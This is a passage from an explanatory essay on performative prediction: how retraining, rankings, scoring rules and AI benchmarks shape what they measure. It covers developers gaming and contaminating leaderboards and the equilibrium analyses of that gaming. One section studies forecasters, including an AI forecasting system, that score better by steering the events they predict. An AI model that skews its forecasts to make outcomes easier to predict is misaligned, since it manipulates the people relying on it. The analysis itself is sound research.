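Farina and Perdomo extend the result to several learners and to populations with memory. The result does not contradict the finding of chaos, because the mixture is stable on average. The rules in the mixture may differ greatly, and a loan applicant faces only one of them. The method can also take many rounds, each of which applies a new rule to real people. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) offers a way to find stable mixtures in few rounds.

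### Whether information can drain away

Depending on the response, repeated refitting can lead to a fixed point, a cycle, chaos or growth without limit. Endless decay is harder to produce in this theory because the distribution map never changes. In the benchmark example with a fixed v, the refitted weight never exceeds 1, so the score always explains at least 1/(1 + v) of the variance in quality.

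Retraining can still lose information for many rounds before it reaches a fixed point. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) discusses language models trained repeatedly on their own output. Such a model can stop producing some kinds of text, which are then missing from the next round's training data. This loss is limited because a model cannot lose more variety than it began with.

As with a constant weight, the loss in the benchmark example can continue indefinitely only if v keeps growing. Even then, readers who adjust lose much less than those who don't. The table assumes that adjusting readers reach the fixed point, by moving halfway each time if necessary.

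| Variance in ease of gaming (v) | Plain refitting | Share explained at the fixed point | Share explained if the weight stays at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | settles | 68% | 50% |
| 2 | settles | 59% | 33% |
| 8 | alternates | 42% | 11% |
| 64 | alternates | 23% | 1.5% |

When v is large, the share that the score explains falls in proportion to 1/v if the weight is constant, but only in proportion to the cube root of 1/v with refitting. An eightfold rise in v therefore cuts the share to about an eighth with a constant weight, but only to about half with refitting.

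None of these results shows how v changes in practice. Brown and colleagues concede that an institution has no clear way to check whether people respond to its rules in a fixed way, let alone how sensitive they are. They therefore take their guarantees to mean only that retraining is sensible if the response is weak enough.

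## The view that a stable measure may still be a bad one

Where a measure settles may matter more to the people who rely on it than whether it settles at all. Perdomo's calibrated forecast was stable, yet almost any other forecast would have had a smaller error. An equilibrium can therefore leave people worse informed than they need to be. Some responses to a measure also change the thing being measured, so one equilibrium can result in worse schools, markets or AI models than another.

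### How far a stable rule can be from the best one

A performatively optimal rule has the lowest error once its own effect on the data counts. The 2020 paper that introduced performative prediction gave some reason to think that stable rules are nearly as good. As Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, restate the result, every stable rule lies within a distance of

2Lε/γ

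of every optimal one. Here ε and γ are the sensitivity and curvature from the convergence theorem, and L is the most that the loss can change when a case moves by one unit. If people barely respond, ε is close to zero and the two kinds of rule nearly coincide.

In the biased-coin example, the stable rule had θ = 0.25 and the optimal one θ = ⅓. Their expected squared errors are 0.1875 and 0.1833, so the stable rule's error is only about 2% higher. Oddly, the optimal rule does better by exaggerating the coin's bias. When x = 1, it predicts heads with a probability of 83%, while the coin lands heads 77% of the time. The exaggeration makes the coin more predictable, which reduces the error by more than the inaccurate forecast adds.

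The guarantee can also be empty. Miller and colleagues construct a case in which the only stable rule is the worst one available. To give it a concrete form, suppose that a music service decides how prominently to display a song, on a scale θ from 0 to 10. Listeners' interest in the song is z = 0.75θ, because people come to like what they often hear. The service's loss is

−θz + θ²/2.

It gains by displaying a song that interests people, and it pays for the space. (A negative loss is a gain.)

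A service that takes the current interest as given will set θ equal to z. If θ starts at 10, it falls to 7.5, then 5.6, then 4.2, and eventually to 0. The loss rises from −25 to −14.1, then −7.9, and eventually to 0. Each refit is right for the current data but leaves the service worse off. The bound is uninformative here because, with L = 10 and γ = 1, it places the two rules within 15 units of each other on a scale only 10 units long. On a scale from 0 to 100, the service would give up a gain of 2,500 instead of 25.

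The convergence theorem applies to this example because retraining converges whenever ε is below γ/β, which is 1 here. Miller and colleagues prove that if ε is at most γ/(2β), and the data also meet a condition on how the loss behaves under intermediate rules, the performative risk is convex, so an owner can find the best rule by moving downhill from any starting point. Between γ/(2β) and γ/β, retraining still converges, but it may converge to the worst rule.

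For some common kinds of response, the risk is convex no matter how strong the response is. Miller and colleagues therefore recommend estimating how a rule changes the data, then choosing one with that effect in mind, much as the researchers in Kenya did.

### Trusting a score less than the data suggest

In the benchmark example with v = 1, readers who keep refitting the weight w settle at 0.682. Their expected squared error is (1 − w)² + w⁴, which is 0.318 at that weight. If they committed to a weight of 0.590, the error would be 0.289. Frankel and Kartik, who work through a case with the same numbers, explain the difference by splitting the error into two parts. One part comes from information that gaming has removed from the score, which no reader can recover. The other comes from readers not making the best use of the score they see.

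| Weight on the score | Error from lost information | Error from misusing the score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1.000 |
| 0.682 | 0.318 | 0 | 0.318 |
| 0.590 | 0.258 | 0.031 | 0.289 |
| 0.4 | 0.138 | 0.248 | 0.386 |
| 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

At the stable weight, readers make the best use of the score, so a small change in the weight does almost no harm. Lowering it also reduces the reward for gaming. A cut from 0.682 to 0.672 removes about 0.0064 of error by reducing gaming and adds only about 0.0004 by making readers use the score less well. Each further cut brings less benefit and more harm, until the two are equal at 0.590.

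Readers need self-control to keep the weight at 0.590. Once developers have adapted to it, the weight that best fits the new scores is 0.742. Readers who switch to 0.742 reduce their error to 0.258 for one round, but it rises to 0.370 when developers respond to the higher reward.

It also requires readers to act together. Suppose thousands of buyers all use the stable weight, and one switches to 0.590. Developers won't notice, so gaming stays the same, and this buyer's error rises from 0.318 to 0.330. If everyone made the same change, everyone's error would fall to 0.289. Frankel and Kartik make the same point about colleges that use test scores to choose students. A college that underuses the scores loses out to its competitors, so Frankel and Kartik expect a market with many colleges to end up at the fixed point and admit students less accurately than a single large institution could. They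 suggest that a government could intervene.

For benchmarks, someone has to control the decisions that depend on the scores, as a regulator does when it attaches duties to them. It would not be enough for a leaderboard to shrink its published scores towards the average, because readers who knew the formula would undo the shrinkage.

If quality and ease of gaming are unrelated, the best weight is always between 79% and 100% of the stable one, so readers need to reduce the stable weight only modestly. Keeping the stable weight can be far more harmful if the developers of weak models are also the most willing to game. Frankel and Kartik think this plausible for online sellers, since those who buy fake reviews may also cut corners on their products. Gaming then raises the weakest models' scores most and narrows the gaps between scores. Readers who refit will magnify the remaining differences,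 which strengthens the incentive to game. In an extreme case, ease of gaming has a standard deviation of 0.26 and a correlation of −0.999 with quality. The only stable weight is then about 3.8, with an error of 0.97, which is hardly better than ignoring the scores. A weight of 1.9 would reduce the error to 0.003.

Readers should sometimes trust a score *more* than the data suggest. Buyers may value a developer's skill at preparing for tests, perhaps because a company that can tune a model for a benchmark can also tune it for a customer. In Frankel and Kartik's model, readers can estimate a weighted average of quality and this skill. With the cost of gaming used here, the extra trust is warranted if the skill has more than about 38% of the weight.

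### Forecasters who gain by steering

In the benchmark example, gaming cannot change a model's quality, so a lower error always means better information. But when a measure can change the thing it measures, a lower error may only mean that someone has made that thing easier to predict, as with the biased coin.

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies forecasters who are free to do this. A strictly proper scoring rule pays forecasters so that they expect to earn the most by reporting exactly what they believe, provided the forecast does not influence the event. One such rule deducts the forecast's squared error from a fixed fee.

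Suppose that a public forecast of p makes the probability of an event 0.3 + 0.5p. Only a forecast of 60% matches the resulting probability, and its expected squared error is 0.24. But a forecast of 100% raises the probability to 80% and has an expected squared error of 0.20. The forecaster scores better with a forecast that is off by 20 percentage points than with the accurate one, because an event with a probability of 80% is easier to predict than one with a probability of 60%.

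Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper scoring rule has cases of this kind, even if there is exactly one correct forecast and the event responds only weakly to the forecast. Under fairly mild assumptions about how the outcome varies with the forecast, the highest-scoring forecast is almost never correct, except possibly when it assigns some outcome a probability of zero or one. They also simulated events with five possible outcomes and random linear responses. In the 948 runs that finished, the highest-scoring forecast was on average 0.10 away from the true probabilities, which is about the error of a forecast that is 7 percentage points too high for one outcome and 7 too low for another.

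If there are only two outcomes and the strength of the response to a forecast has a known limit, a suitable scoring rule can make the error in the best-paid forecast as small as one likes. Such a rule is hardly practical, because the stakes have to vary enormously. A forecaster might lose millions of dollars for a mistake when the true probability is near two thirds, and a few cents for the same mistake near one half. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

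Retraining avoids the problem because a forecaster who takes the probabilities as given at each step has no reason to steer them. Stable forecasts are therefore honest in a way that optimal ones usually aren't. But there may be several stable forecasts, and retraining does not necessarily lead to the best one. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper whose AI system forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Under their formula, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be correct if published. Repeated correction moves a first forecast of 50% down to 10% and one of 70% up to 90%, so whether depositors keep their savings may depend on the newspaper's first forecast.

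As in Perdomo's example, accuracy does not settle the choice, since forecasts of 10% and 90% have the same expected squared error, 0.09.

### Option prices and law schools

The best-known real-world example of a model that changed what it described comes from finance. An option is the right to buy (a call) or sell (a put) an asset at a set price on or before some date. In 1973 Fischer Black, Myron Scholes and Robert C. Merton published a theory of what options should cost, and the first modern options exchange opened in Chicago the same year. In *An Engine, Not a Camera* (2006), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie asks how the theory affected the market. In his article *Is Economics Performative?* (2006), he calls economics performative if it acts on the reality it describes.

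Prices came to fit the theory well. MacKenzie and Yuval Millo's *Constructing a market, performing theory* (2003) argues that this happened because the market changed in ways that made the theory's assumptions more accurate and because traders used the theory for arbitrage, not because the theory had discovered an existing pattern. If the formula valued an option at $4 and it was selling at $5, a trader could sell the option and buy shares to offset the risk. Enough such sales would bring the price down towards $4. The University of Turku blog post *Performativity in Science. The Rise and Fall of the Black-Scholes Model* (2023) emphasises that the model had this effect only because outside factors had created the right conditions.

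Nicolas Brisset dates the model's success to the years from 1973 to 1987. On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones index fell by 22.6%. The S&P 500 index fell by about 20%, but futures on it, which should have moved with it, fell by 29%. Portfolio insurance, a practical use of option theory, was probably among the causes. Many large funds had bought this strategy, which imitates a put option by selling shares or futures as prices fall. When many funds did this at once, their selling pushed prices down further. Economists still disagree about how much portfolio insurance contributed to the crash.

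After the crash, prices no longer fitted the formula as well. The formula requires an estimate of volatility, which measures how much the share price fluctuates. This estimate should be the same for every option on the same shares, but traders now charged more for protection against a large fall. For example, if an index stands at 100 and interest is ignored, the formula values a three-month option to sell it at 80 at 4 cents if volatility is 20%, and at 40 cents if it is 30%. If that option sells for 40 cents while options with a set price near 100 sell at prices that imply 20%, no single volatility fits both.

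MacKenzie calls this kind of reversal, in which using a theory makes it less accurate, "counterperformativity". The theory's use probably helped to undo the fit, though traders could have learned the same lesson about large falls from a crash with another cause. In either case, the fit had lasted for years without showing that the arrangement was safe. It may even have made things worse by making funds confident enough to rely on the theory.

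Rankings of law schools are closer to AI leaderboards. *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007), by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, draws on interviews with law school administrators and faculty to study the effects of the annual *U.S. News & World Report* ranking. Schools gamed the formula, for example by placing students with low test scores in part-time programmes because it counted only full-time students. The ranking also changed the schools themselves, as applicants preferred higher-ranked schools and schools moved scholarship money towards applicants with high test scores. Past rankings also affected later ones, because surveys of reputation made up 40% of the formula and the academics and lawyers who answered them knew little about most schools except their rank.

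A simple model with otherwise invented numbers shows what this can do. Suppose a school's score is 60% resources and 40% reputation, its reputation equals its last score, and each point of score attracts half a point of extra resources. One school starts a point ahead of another in both resources and reputation. Its lead in score grows from 1 point to 1.3, 1.51 and 1.66, and eventually settles at 2, when its lead in resources is also 2.

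At that point the ranking is stable and its scores match the schools' resources exactly, so an auditor comparing the two would find no error. But half of the gap exists only because someone published a ranking, and students at the lower school have fewer resources as a result.

Espeland and Sauder's interviews are good evidence that schools changed their behavior and that the people in charge blamed the ranking. They are weaker evidence of how large the effects were. Nobody could observe the same schools without a ranking, and deans whose schools had fallen in it had a reason to blame the formula.

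### Which effects last

In *Performativity Rationalized* (2016), the philosopher Francesco Guala uses game theory to respond to claims about performativity. He argues that a theory can shape behaviour durably only if it describes an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by being the only one to depart from it. On this view, getting people to believe a formula is not enough to make it true. Traders who priced options by an arbitrary formula, for example, would have lost money to anyone with a better one.

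The law school ranking passes Guala's test. A dean who ignores it loses applicants and probably money, so deans keep taking it into account even if they think it is foolish. The option formula also passed for some years, but after October 1987 traders stopped selling protection against a crash at the formula's price because doing so risked ruin.

Guala's argument is a useful correction to loose claims that measures "construct" reality. But it explains which effects last, and a self-enforcing effect can still be bad. For the many separate buyers in the benchmark example, the weight of 0.682 is self-enforcing and the better weight of 0.590 is not. His argument also suggests that bad measures survive because the people who could replace them would each have to act against their own interest.

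### Benchmarks that steer research

*Constructing Capabilities* (Grill, 2024) applies the idea of performativity to tests of generative AI. Grill argues that a model's capabilities are "contested constructions and situated accomplishments" rather than fixed quantities that exist before anyone measures them. Companies use test results to persuade customers and investors. For example, when Google introduced its Gemini Ultra model in December 2023, it presented the model's score of 90% on one multiple-choice benchmark under the heading "general". Public failures can also be expensive, as when a mistake by Google's chatbot Bard during a product demonstration reduced the company's market value by about $100 billion in a day.

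The claim that capabilities are constructions goes too far if taken literally, because when a model repairs a faulty program, the program works regardless of how people describe the model. Grill is more convincing about how people choose and name tasks. A benchmark for "emotion recognition" may only test whether a system agrees with people's interpretations of staged photographs, and he suggests calling the task "expression classification". He would also replace "accuracy" with a term such as "test agreement".

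Grill also points out that developers use tests to improve models. They can train on new benchmark data and use low scores to decide what to work on. To that extent a benchmark helps shape what it measures, as the law school ranking did. Researchers don't always choose these influential benchmarks for their merits. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* describes how a benchmark can become standard because it first appeared with a model that turned out to be popular. ImageNet became a standard test partly because a competition based on it was unexpectedly successful. Orr and Kang (2024), in *AI as a Sport*, trace the present limitations of benchmarking to a longer history of collaboration, standardisation and competition.

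Once a benchmark is standard, researchers have a reason to keep using it, because they want to compare their results with everyone else's. It therefore passes Guala's test, but so might a different benchmark that steered research towards more useful work. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* cites a study by Blagec and colleagues that compared clinical benchmarks with what medical practitioners said they needed from AI. Most benchmarks did not meet those needs, and the tasks that practitioners wanted most urgently had no benchmarks. The review also cites Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's argument that leaderboards have let very energy-inefficient models reach the top because the rankings ignore practical drawbacks such as energy use.

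If benchmarks steer research, people can choose them partly for where they steer it. Grill wants testing to include the people AI systems affect, and to compare systems through detailed reports and user studies as well as scores. Frankel and Kartik's analysis also supports the idea of choosing measures partly for what they encourage. They note that someone who wants to encourage higher scores for their own sake, as a firm might if the test task is itself useful work, should put more weight on the score than someone who only wants information.

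The benchmark example can include this. Suppose that developers also respond to a higher weight with real investment, which improves all models equally and is worth b to readers for each unit of weight. Readers then want to minimise

(1 − w)² + w⁴ − bw.

With b = 0, the best weight is 0.590, as before. It rises with b and reaches the stable weight of 0.682 when b is about 0.64. If investment is worth more than that, readers should trust the score more than the data justify and accept the extra gaming. A benchmark can therefore be worth having even if it is a rather poor measure.

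Companies can use the same reasoning to excuse almost any benchmark, since they can always claim that the work it encourages is useful. Grill objects that those with a stake in the technology's success also control much of the testing. A benchmark's own scores cannot show whether the work was worth doing, because they will rise either way. Blagec and colleagues used a better check by asking clinicians, who did not build the models, which tasks they wanted AI to do.

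## Whether competition on a benchmark has an equilibrium that ranks by quality

Performative prediction does not fit AI benchmarks exactly. In the theory, an owner keeps refitting a rule while a population responds to it, but a benchmark's designer usually leaves the questions and scoring alone while developers adapt to them. Raman and colleagues describe this as a reversal of the usual direction, since model builders are now the ones who adapt. Readers do the refitting by changing how much they trust the score. In the benchmark example, the readers' weight w was therefore the rule, the developers were the population, and the distribution map gave the scores that arise at each weight.

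That map has to return one definite set of scores for each weight. It did in the example because an extra point earned a developer w whatever other developers scored. On a leaderboard, an extra point matters most when it takes a model past a rival, and the rival can respond. Developers might keep responding to one another even if readers never changed their weight, and readers would then have no stable set of scores to refit the weight to.

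Kehrenberg and colleagues relate performative prediction to Stackelberg games, in which a leader moves first and followers respond. A leader who anticipates the response chooses the performatively optimal rule. A benchmark designer is also a leader, but the followers compete with one another, so the designer cannot predict their response without knowing how that competition ends.

### Competition for rank

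Chen and colleagues model the competition as follows. Each developer has one model of quality q. The developers know one another's quality, and the designer does not. All developers choose at the same time how much to train their models for the benchmark. The score v(q, e) depends on quality and on the amount of this training, e, but the training leaves q unchanged, so all of it is gaming. The developer in place r receives a reward R_r, and its payoff is

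R_r − c(e),

where c(e) is the cost of the training. The designer wants a ranking that matches quality exactly and has one tool, which is to give every model the same task-specific training before scoring it. An ordinary benchmark sets the amount of this training to zero.

The results depend on these assumptions:

- With equal training, a better model scores higher.
- Further training never helps more than earlier training did, and the score approaches a ceiling.
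- The extra training that a weaker model needs to match a better one does not shrink as the target score rises.
- Each further unit of training costs at least as much as the one before.

Suppose that nobody trains for the benchmark, and let e_r be the training with which the developer in place r could just overtake the model above. Chen and colleagues prove that nobody has a reason to start if and only if, at every place below the first,

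c(e_r) ≥ R_{r−1} − R_r.

The condition is that overtaking the next model costs a developer at least as much as it brings in. Checking adjacent places is enough, because under the last two assumptions a jump of two places costs at least as much as the two single steps together. If the condition fails at any place, the game has no pure equilibrium, that is, no equilibrium in which every developer picks a definite amount of training instead of choosing at random.

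The first step of the proof is to show that any pure equilibrium ranks the models by quality. Suppose a weaker model ranked above a better one. By the third assumption, the better model's developer could reach the rival's score with no more training than the rival would save by dropping to the better model's score. At least one of the two developers would therefore gain by changing its score, so this ranking cannot be an equilibrium. When the models are ranked by quality, the developer in last place gains nothing from training because it cannot fall any further, so it stops. The next developer up can then stay ahead without training, so it stops too, and the same reasoning applies to each developer up to the top.

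An ordinary benchmark therefore either has a pure equilibrium, in which nobody games it and the ranking is right, or has no pure equilibrium. The abstract claims that current benchmarks generally have no equilibrium, but the theorem shows this only where the reward for overtaking exceeds the effort it takes. Two passages in the paper attribute the lack of an equilibrium to small differences in reward, but by the theorem it results from large ones. Still, developers do prepare for benchmarks, which in this model they would not do in a pure equilibrium.

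### A leaderboard with two developers

An example with invented numbers shows what can happen instead. Without preparation, developer A's model would score 80 and developer B's 79. Each extra point reduces a developer's payoff by 1, first place adds 5, and second place adds nothing.

If neither prepares, B can spend slightly more than 1 and win 5. A can then regain the lead for almost nothing, B can add a little more, and so on until B's score is about 84. Beyond that, first place would cost B more than it is worth, so B gives up and returns to 79. A no longer needs its extra points, so it stops preparing with its next model, and B can again take the lead for about 1. Readers and developers produced a similar cycle in the benchmark example, but here readers do nothing.

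Developers who cannot see each other's preparations have to guess instead of taking turns like this. The example has an equilibrium in which both choose at random, a kind that Chen and colleagues do not study. Each developer does nothing with probability 1/5. Otherwise, A adds between 0 and 4 points and B between 1 and 5, with every amount in the range equally likely. If A adds a points, it comes first with probability (1 + a)/5, which is worth 1 + a, so A is left with 1 whatever it chooses. If B adds b points, it comes first with probability b/5, which is worth b, so B is left with nothing. Neither can gain by changing its choice.

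In this equilibrium, the weaker model comes first 48% of the time, and the developers together spend 4 on average to compete for a prize of 5. More generally, let h be the cost of overtaking as a share of the reward, which is 0.2 here. The better model then leads with probability

(1 + h²)/2.

This is 52% at h = 0.2, 63% at 0.5, 82% at 0.8 and 100% at h = 1, where the condition of Chen and colleagues holds. So a benchmark without a pure equilibrium can still reach a state in which nobody wants to change how they choose, while its ranking of two close models is little better than chance.

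Both developers in this example pay the same for a point. Chen and colleagues also consider developers whose costs differ by a constant factor, and show that this game is equivalent to one with equal costs and a different score function. But their ranking result then requires the new score function to meet the same assumptions, and it may not. If a point costs A 10 and still costs B 1, B's model would outscore A's when both spend the same amount above about 1.1, which violates the first assumption.

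The random equilibrium is now much worse. B always prepares and aims for a score between 80 and 80.5. A would have to spend up to 5 to keep pace, and it does nothing 90% of the time. The weaker model leads 95% of the time. As in the benchmark example, most of the damage comes from differences in how easily developers can game the score.

### Giving every model the same training

Chen and colleagues call the shared training "tune-before-test", and others call it "train-before-test". It works through diminishing returns, moving all models to a flatter part of their learning curves, where each further point takes more training. Chen and colleagues prove that adding more shared training never makes overtaking easier, so once there is enough to deter every developer, adding more keeps them deterred.

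To estimate how much is enough, they assume that the log-odds of a score, after adjustment for a floor and a ceiling, follow

α + β log(1 + e).

The parameter β measures how much a model gains from training, and γ is the weaker model's β divided by the better one's. If the two models have the same floor and ceiling, the weaker one draws level after shared training of Δ when its total training satisfies

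1 + Δ + e = (1 + e₀) × (1 + Δ)^{1/γ},

where e₀ is the training that it would need if Δ were zero. Chen and colleagues put e₀ at 13.7 and γ at 0.33 for the pair of models that they consider hardest to stabilise. With Δ = 4, the right-hand side is over 1,800. Four units of shared training would therefore deter a developer for whom moving up is worth 1,000 units.

The figure of 1,000 is only an assumption, but the answer isn't very sensitive to it. A reward a thousand times larger would require about 40 units. The answer is more sensitive to γ. If the weaker model learned as fast as the better one (γ = 1), the two answers would be about 72 and 73,000.

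The evidence comes from five sizes of Qwen2.5, a publicly downloadable family of language models, ranging from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Chen and colleagues trained them on Winogrande, a benchmark in which a model has to work out what a pronoun refers to, and used size as a stand-in for quality. As the theory assumes, larger models scored higher at every stage, gains shrank with training, and the smaller models' disadvantage did not narrow at higher scores. Changing the ranking would have taken 18 further steps of eight examples each without shared training, and 384,668 such steps after 3,000 shared steps.

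The second number is an extrapolation. The longest training run had 3,000 steps, and the estimate is for a run about 128 times as long, or some three million examples. The curve may well have a different shape that far out. The models also came from one developer and had probably been prepared in similar ways, so the experiment could not show what happens when some developers are much better at gaming than others. Zhang and colleagues, who proposed the procedure in 2025, tested it on more varied models and found that it made rankings agree better across benchmarks. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the shared training costs money and may make it harder to distinguish a model's ability from its capacity to adapt during the evaluation.

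### Training on the test questions

Shared practice offers less protection against a developer who has trained a model on the test questions, because the model may still remember the answers. Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025), in *GAPERON*, did this deliberately. They built French and English language models with up to 24 billion parameters, then continued training some of them, called Garlic, on a mixture that included benchmark test sets. The Garlic models reached competitive scores, even on benchmarks whose questions were not in the mixture, but the quality of their writing fell moderately. Even when test sets made up 75% of the mixture, Garlic only modestly outscored comparable open models.

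Contamination can also happen by accident. Developers often use automatic filters to select good text from the web, and Godey and colleagues found that such filters tend to score leaked test questions very highly. They model contamination as a game between developers and argue that the field currently rewards it, whether active or passive.

A minimal game of this kind, again with invented numbers, shows why the risk of detection matters. Two equally good developers compete for a prize of 10, so each can expect 5. Training on the test brings a developer 5 more than staying clean, whatever the other does: it wins the whole prize if the rival is clean, and otherwise avoids losing it. The training costs 1 in worse writing. With probability p someone detects it, and the developer loses reputation worth 20. Cheating pays if

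5 > 1 + 20p,

or if p is below 20%. Below that level both developers cheat, still expect 5 each from the prize, and end up worse off than if neither had cheated. Above it, neither does. A small change in the chance of detection can therefore switch a whole field from one equilibrium to the other. Accidental leaks make the clean equilibrium harder to sustain, because a developer who is caught can plausibly blame the filter and lose less reputation.

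### Luck in the scores

Chen and colleagues treat scores as exact and say that their results also apply to expected scores when the evaluation is noisy. This is doubtful because rewards depend on the published ranking, which noise can change. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) points out that public leaderboards rank noisy estimates, so they reward luck in the sample of questions as well as ability, and the winner's score tends to be too high.

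Noise makes rankings less accurate, but it also weakens the incentive to game them. In the earlier example, A and B are at 80 and 79, with equal costs. If the test has 200 questions and the errors in the two scores are independent, the difference between the scores has a standard deviation of about 4 points. An extra point then costs 1 but raises the chance of coming first by at most 10 percentage points, which is worth 0.5. Neither developer prepares, and the better model leads about 60% of the time, compared with 52% on the exact test, where both developers gamed the score.

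With 800 questions, preparing is still never worthwhile, and the better model leads 69% of the time. Preparing becomes worthwhile with 20,000 questions. If A doesn't prepare, B can raise its chance of first place from under 1% to 89% by adding 1.5 points to its score.

Making a benchmark more precise therefore reduces luck, but it also makes each point gained by gaming more valuable when the leading models are close. An approximation in *SOTA or Luck?* implies that halving the overstatement in the winner's score takes about four times as many tasks.

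Noise also gives developers a reason to enter several versions of one model, which Chen and colleagues leave out. Hays and colleagues propose that developers rank their own models, and that no model may score higher than one its developer ranked above it, so a lucky copy would gain nothing. However, a developer may do better by lying about the order. For example, it might have little chance of winning the main leaderboard but have an open model that could win the separate leaderboard for open models. If it truthfully ranks another of its models higher and that model gets an unluckily low score, the rule lowers the open model's score too. Hays and colleagues therefore also consider a version that overrides the developer's ranking of two models once there are enough votes to order them confidently.

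### Competition through real investment

Raman and colleagues change two of these assumptions. Investment improves a model's ability instead of only its score, and developers care about the share of contests they win, not their rank. With one capability, a developer's chance of beating a rival is

1/(1 + e^{−τd}),

where d is its lead in ability and τ measures how sharply the evaluation separates models. At a very high τ, even a tiny lead almost guarantees a win, so a contest between two developers becomes much like the exact ranking of Chen and colleagues.

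A pure equilibrium exists if the returns to investment diminish quickly enough compared with the sharpness of the evaluation. Suppose that investing m produces an ability of a·log(1 + m). The general condition then becomes

aτ ≤ 1.

The odds of beating a given rival are proportional to (1 + m)^{aτ}, so the condition means that doubling 1 + m at most doubles the odds. If a and τ are both 1 and each unit of investment costs a tenth of the value of a certain win, two such developers each invest 1.5 units, and neither would gain by investing more or less.

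Raman and colleagues also give a case without diminishing returns, in which ability equals investment and each unit costs α. No pure equilibrium exists if τ > 4α:

1. When the developers are level, an extra unit raises the chance of winning by about τ/4, which is more than it costs, so both want to invest more.
2. When one is behind, its chance of winning rises faster the closer it gets. Stopping partway makes no sense, so it either invests nothing or tries to overtake.
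3. If it invests nothing, the leader settles on some amount, and the developer behind can then gain by investing twice as much.

With α = 0.1 and τ = 1, for example, the leader invests 2.06 and wins 89% of contests against a rival that invests nothing. The rival's payoff is 0.11, but the rival could raise it to 0.47 by investing 4.13.

If τ is below 4α, this case has an equilibrium in which nobody invests. Chen and colleagues consider such an equilibrium ideal because all effort in their setting is gaming. Here, it means competition gives nobody a reason to build a better model. A designer who makes an evaluation less sharp to discourage gaming may therefore also discourage real work.

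When a benchmark covers several capabilities, an equilibrium may not rank models by quality because there is no single order of quality. In one example by Raman and colleagues, two developers compete in two equally weighted categories, and each is four times as productive in one of them. Each developer invests only in its stronger category, where it wins two thirds of the contests. It wins a third in the other category, so the two tie overall. Someone who wants a coding assistant should still prefer one of them. Chen and colleagues can combine several capabilities into a single quality only by giving each capability a weight that suits the benchmark, and a reader with other needs would weight them differently.

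### The record on Arena

Raman and colleagues tested whether developers catch up with one another, using Arena ratings of 422 models from 59 organisations between March 2024 and September 2026. They took the 12 developers that had replaced their top model enough times and compared, in each of eight categories, the old model's gap to its best rival with the new model's improvement.

The catch-up coefficient was 0.48, with a standard error of about 0.12, so a gap that was 10 rating points larger was associated with 4.8 points more improvement. Chance could produce some of this association, because a model with an unluckily low rating has a larger measured gap and its successor will seem to improve more. Raman and colleagues corrected the 0.48 for such errors. They also split 116,257 votes at random into two halves and found that chance alone produced a coefficient of only about 0.10.

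The field also became more crowded. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the leader's margin over the tenth-place model shrank by 53%, and its margin over the fiftieth-place model by 66%. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader rose 2.4-fold.

Raman and colleagues caution that these results do not establish that evaluation caused the convergence, since competition and model development evolve together. One of their checks supports this caution, because when they separated a developer's own weakness from its rival's strength, they found no evidence that a stronger rival led to larger gains (coefficient −0.08, standard error 0.12). A developer that fixes its worst faults because its users complain would produce the same pattern without a leaderboard.

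Whatever its cause, crowding makes the better model less likely to lead. In the example with A and B, suppose the gap between them halves while the reward and the cost per point stay the same. If overtaking used to cost 80% of the reward, it now costs 40%, and the better model's chance of leading falls from 82% to 58%. Chen and colleagues expect the same difficulty on old benchmarks where all the leading models do well, and on new ones where they all do badly.

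### Choosing which items to reward

If investment follows rewards, a benchmark designer can also influence it by changing how much each question counts. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a principal–agent problem, in which a principal sets the terms of a reward and an agent decides how hard to work for it. Here the principal is the designer and the agent is a single developer who dislikes risk.

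With one item, let W be the value to society of an extra point and k the weight that the designer gives it. The developer works until it has raised the score by I·k, where I is the item's improvability. This brings society W·I·k, costs the developer I·k²/2 in effort, and exposes it to a risk that it would pay r·s·k²/2 to avoid. Here s is the variance of the score for a given effort, and r measures dislike of risk. The total is largest at

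k = W × I/(I + r·s).

If I and r·s are both 1, the item should count for half its social value. If it becomes four times as noisy, it should count for a fifth. The formula resembles Lucas's for the seller who cannot tell one price movement from another, but here noise lowers the weight because it makes effort risky for the developer, not because readers learn less from the score.

With several items, the formula becomes a matrix equation that also accounts for work that improves more than one of them. Suppose one item measures something valuable with a noise variance of 4, and another measures something worthless with a variance of 1. If the same work improves both equally, and improvability and r are both 1, the best weights are 1/9 for the valuable item and 4/9 for the worthless one. A worthless item can therefore deserve most of the weight if developers can improve on it only by doing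 something useful. If a developer finds a way to improve on that item alone, this reason for weighting it no longer holds.

Haupt and colleagues applied these ideas to questions from OLMES, a standard collection of language-model benchmarks. They estimated improvability from models trained on different amounts of data, and noise from training runs that differed only in their random starting point. For social value, they used a survey of 1,500 workers about which tasks they wanted AI to take over or help with. Few of the questions involved the kinds of work that workers most wanted improved. The cheapest way to raise the score was fine-tuning on example answers for half of the questions, and pretraining for only 14%. Weighting the questions equally would therefore tend to steer developers towards what fine-tuning can improve.

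As Haupt and colleagues say, these are rough stand-ins for the quantities in the theory. Workers' wishes are also only one possible standard of value. The models were small, with 4 billion parameters for the cost estimates and 410 million for noise. Still, the cost estimates show that researchers can measure, question by question, how hard it is to raise a score, though not how that difficulty varies between developers.

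### Which assumptions have evidence behind them

The models differ in what they let developers do:

| | Chen and colleagues | Raman and colleagues | Haupt and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What effort raises | The score only | Ability | Items of differing social value |
| What developers are paid for | Rank | Share of contests won | Weighted score |
| Developers | Several | Several | One |
| Pure equilibrium | Only if overtaking never pays | If returns diminish fast enough | Always |

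The best-supported assumption is that training on a task has diminishing returns, as the Qwen2.5 curves show. But this gives little indication of how much a particular developer can gain. Godey and colleagues trained a version of their models on growing amounts of instruction-style data, including the official training sets of some benchmarks, and found no significant improvement over the version without this phase. The gain from preparation may therefore depend on know-how that only some developers have, and in that situation B's weaker model led 95% of the time.

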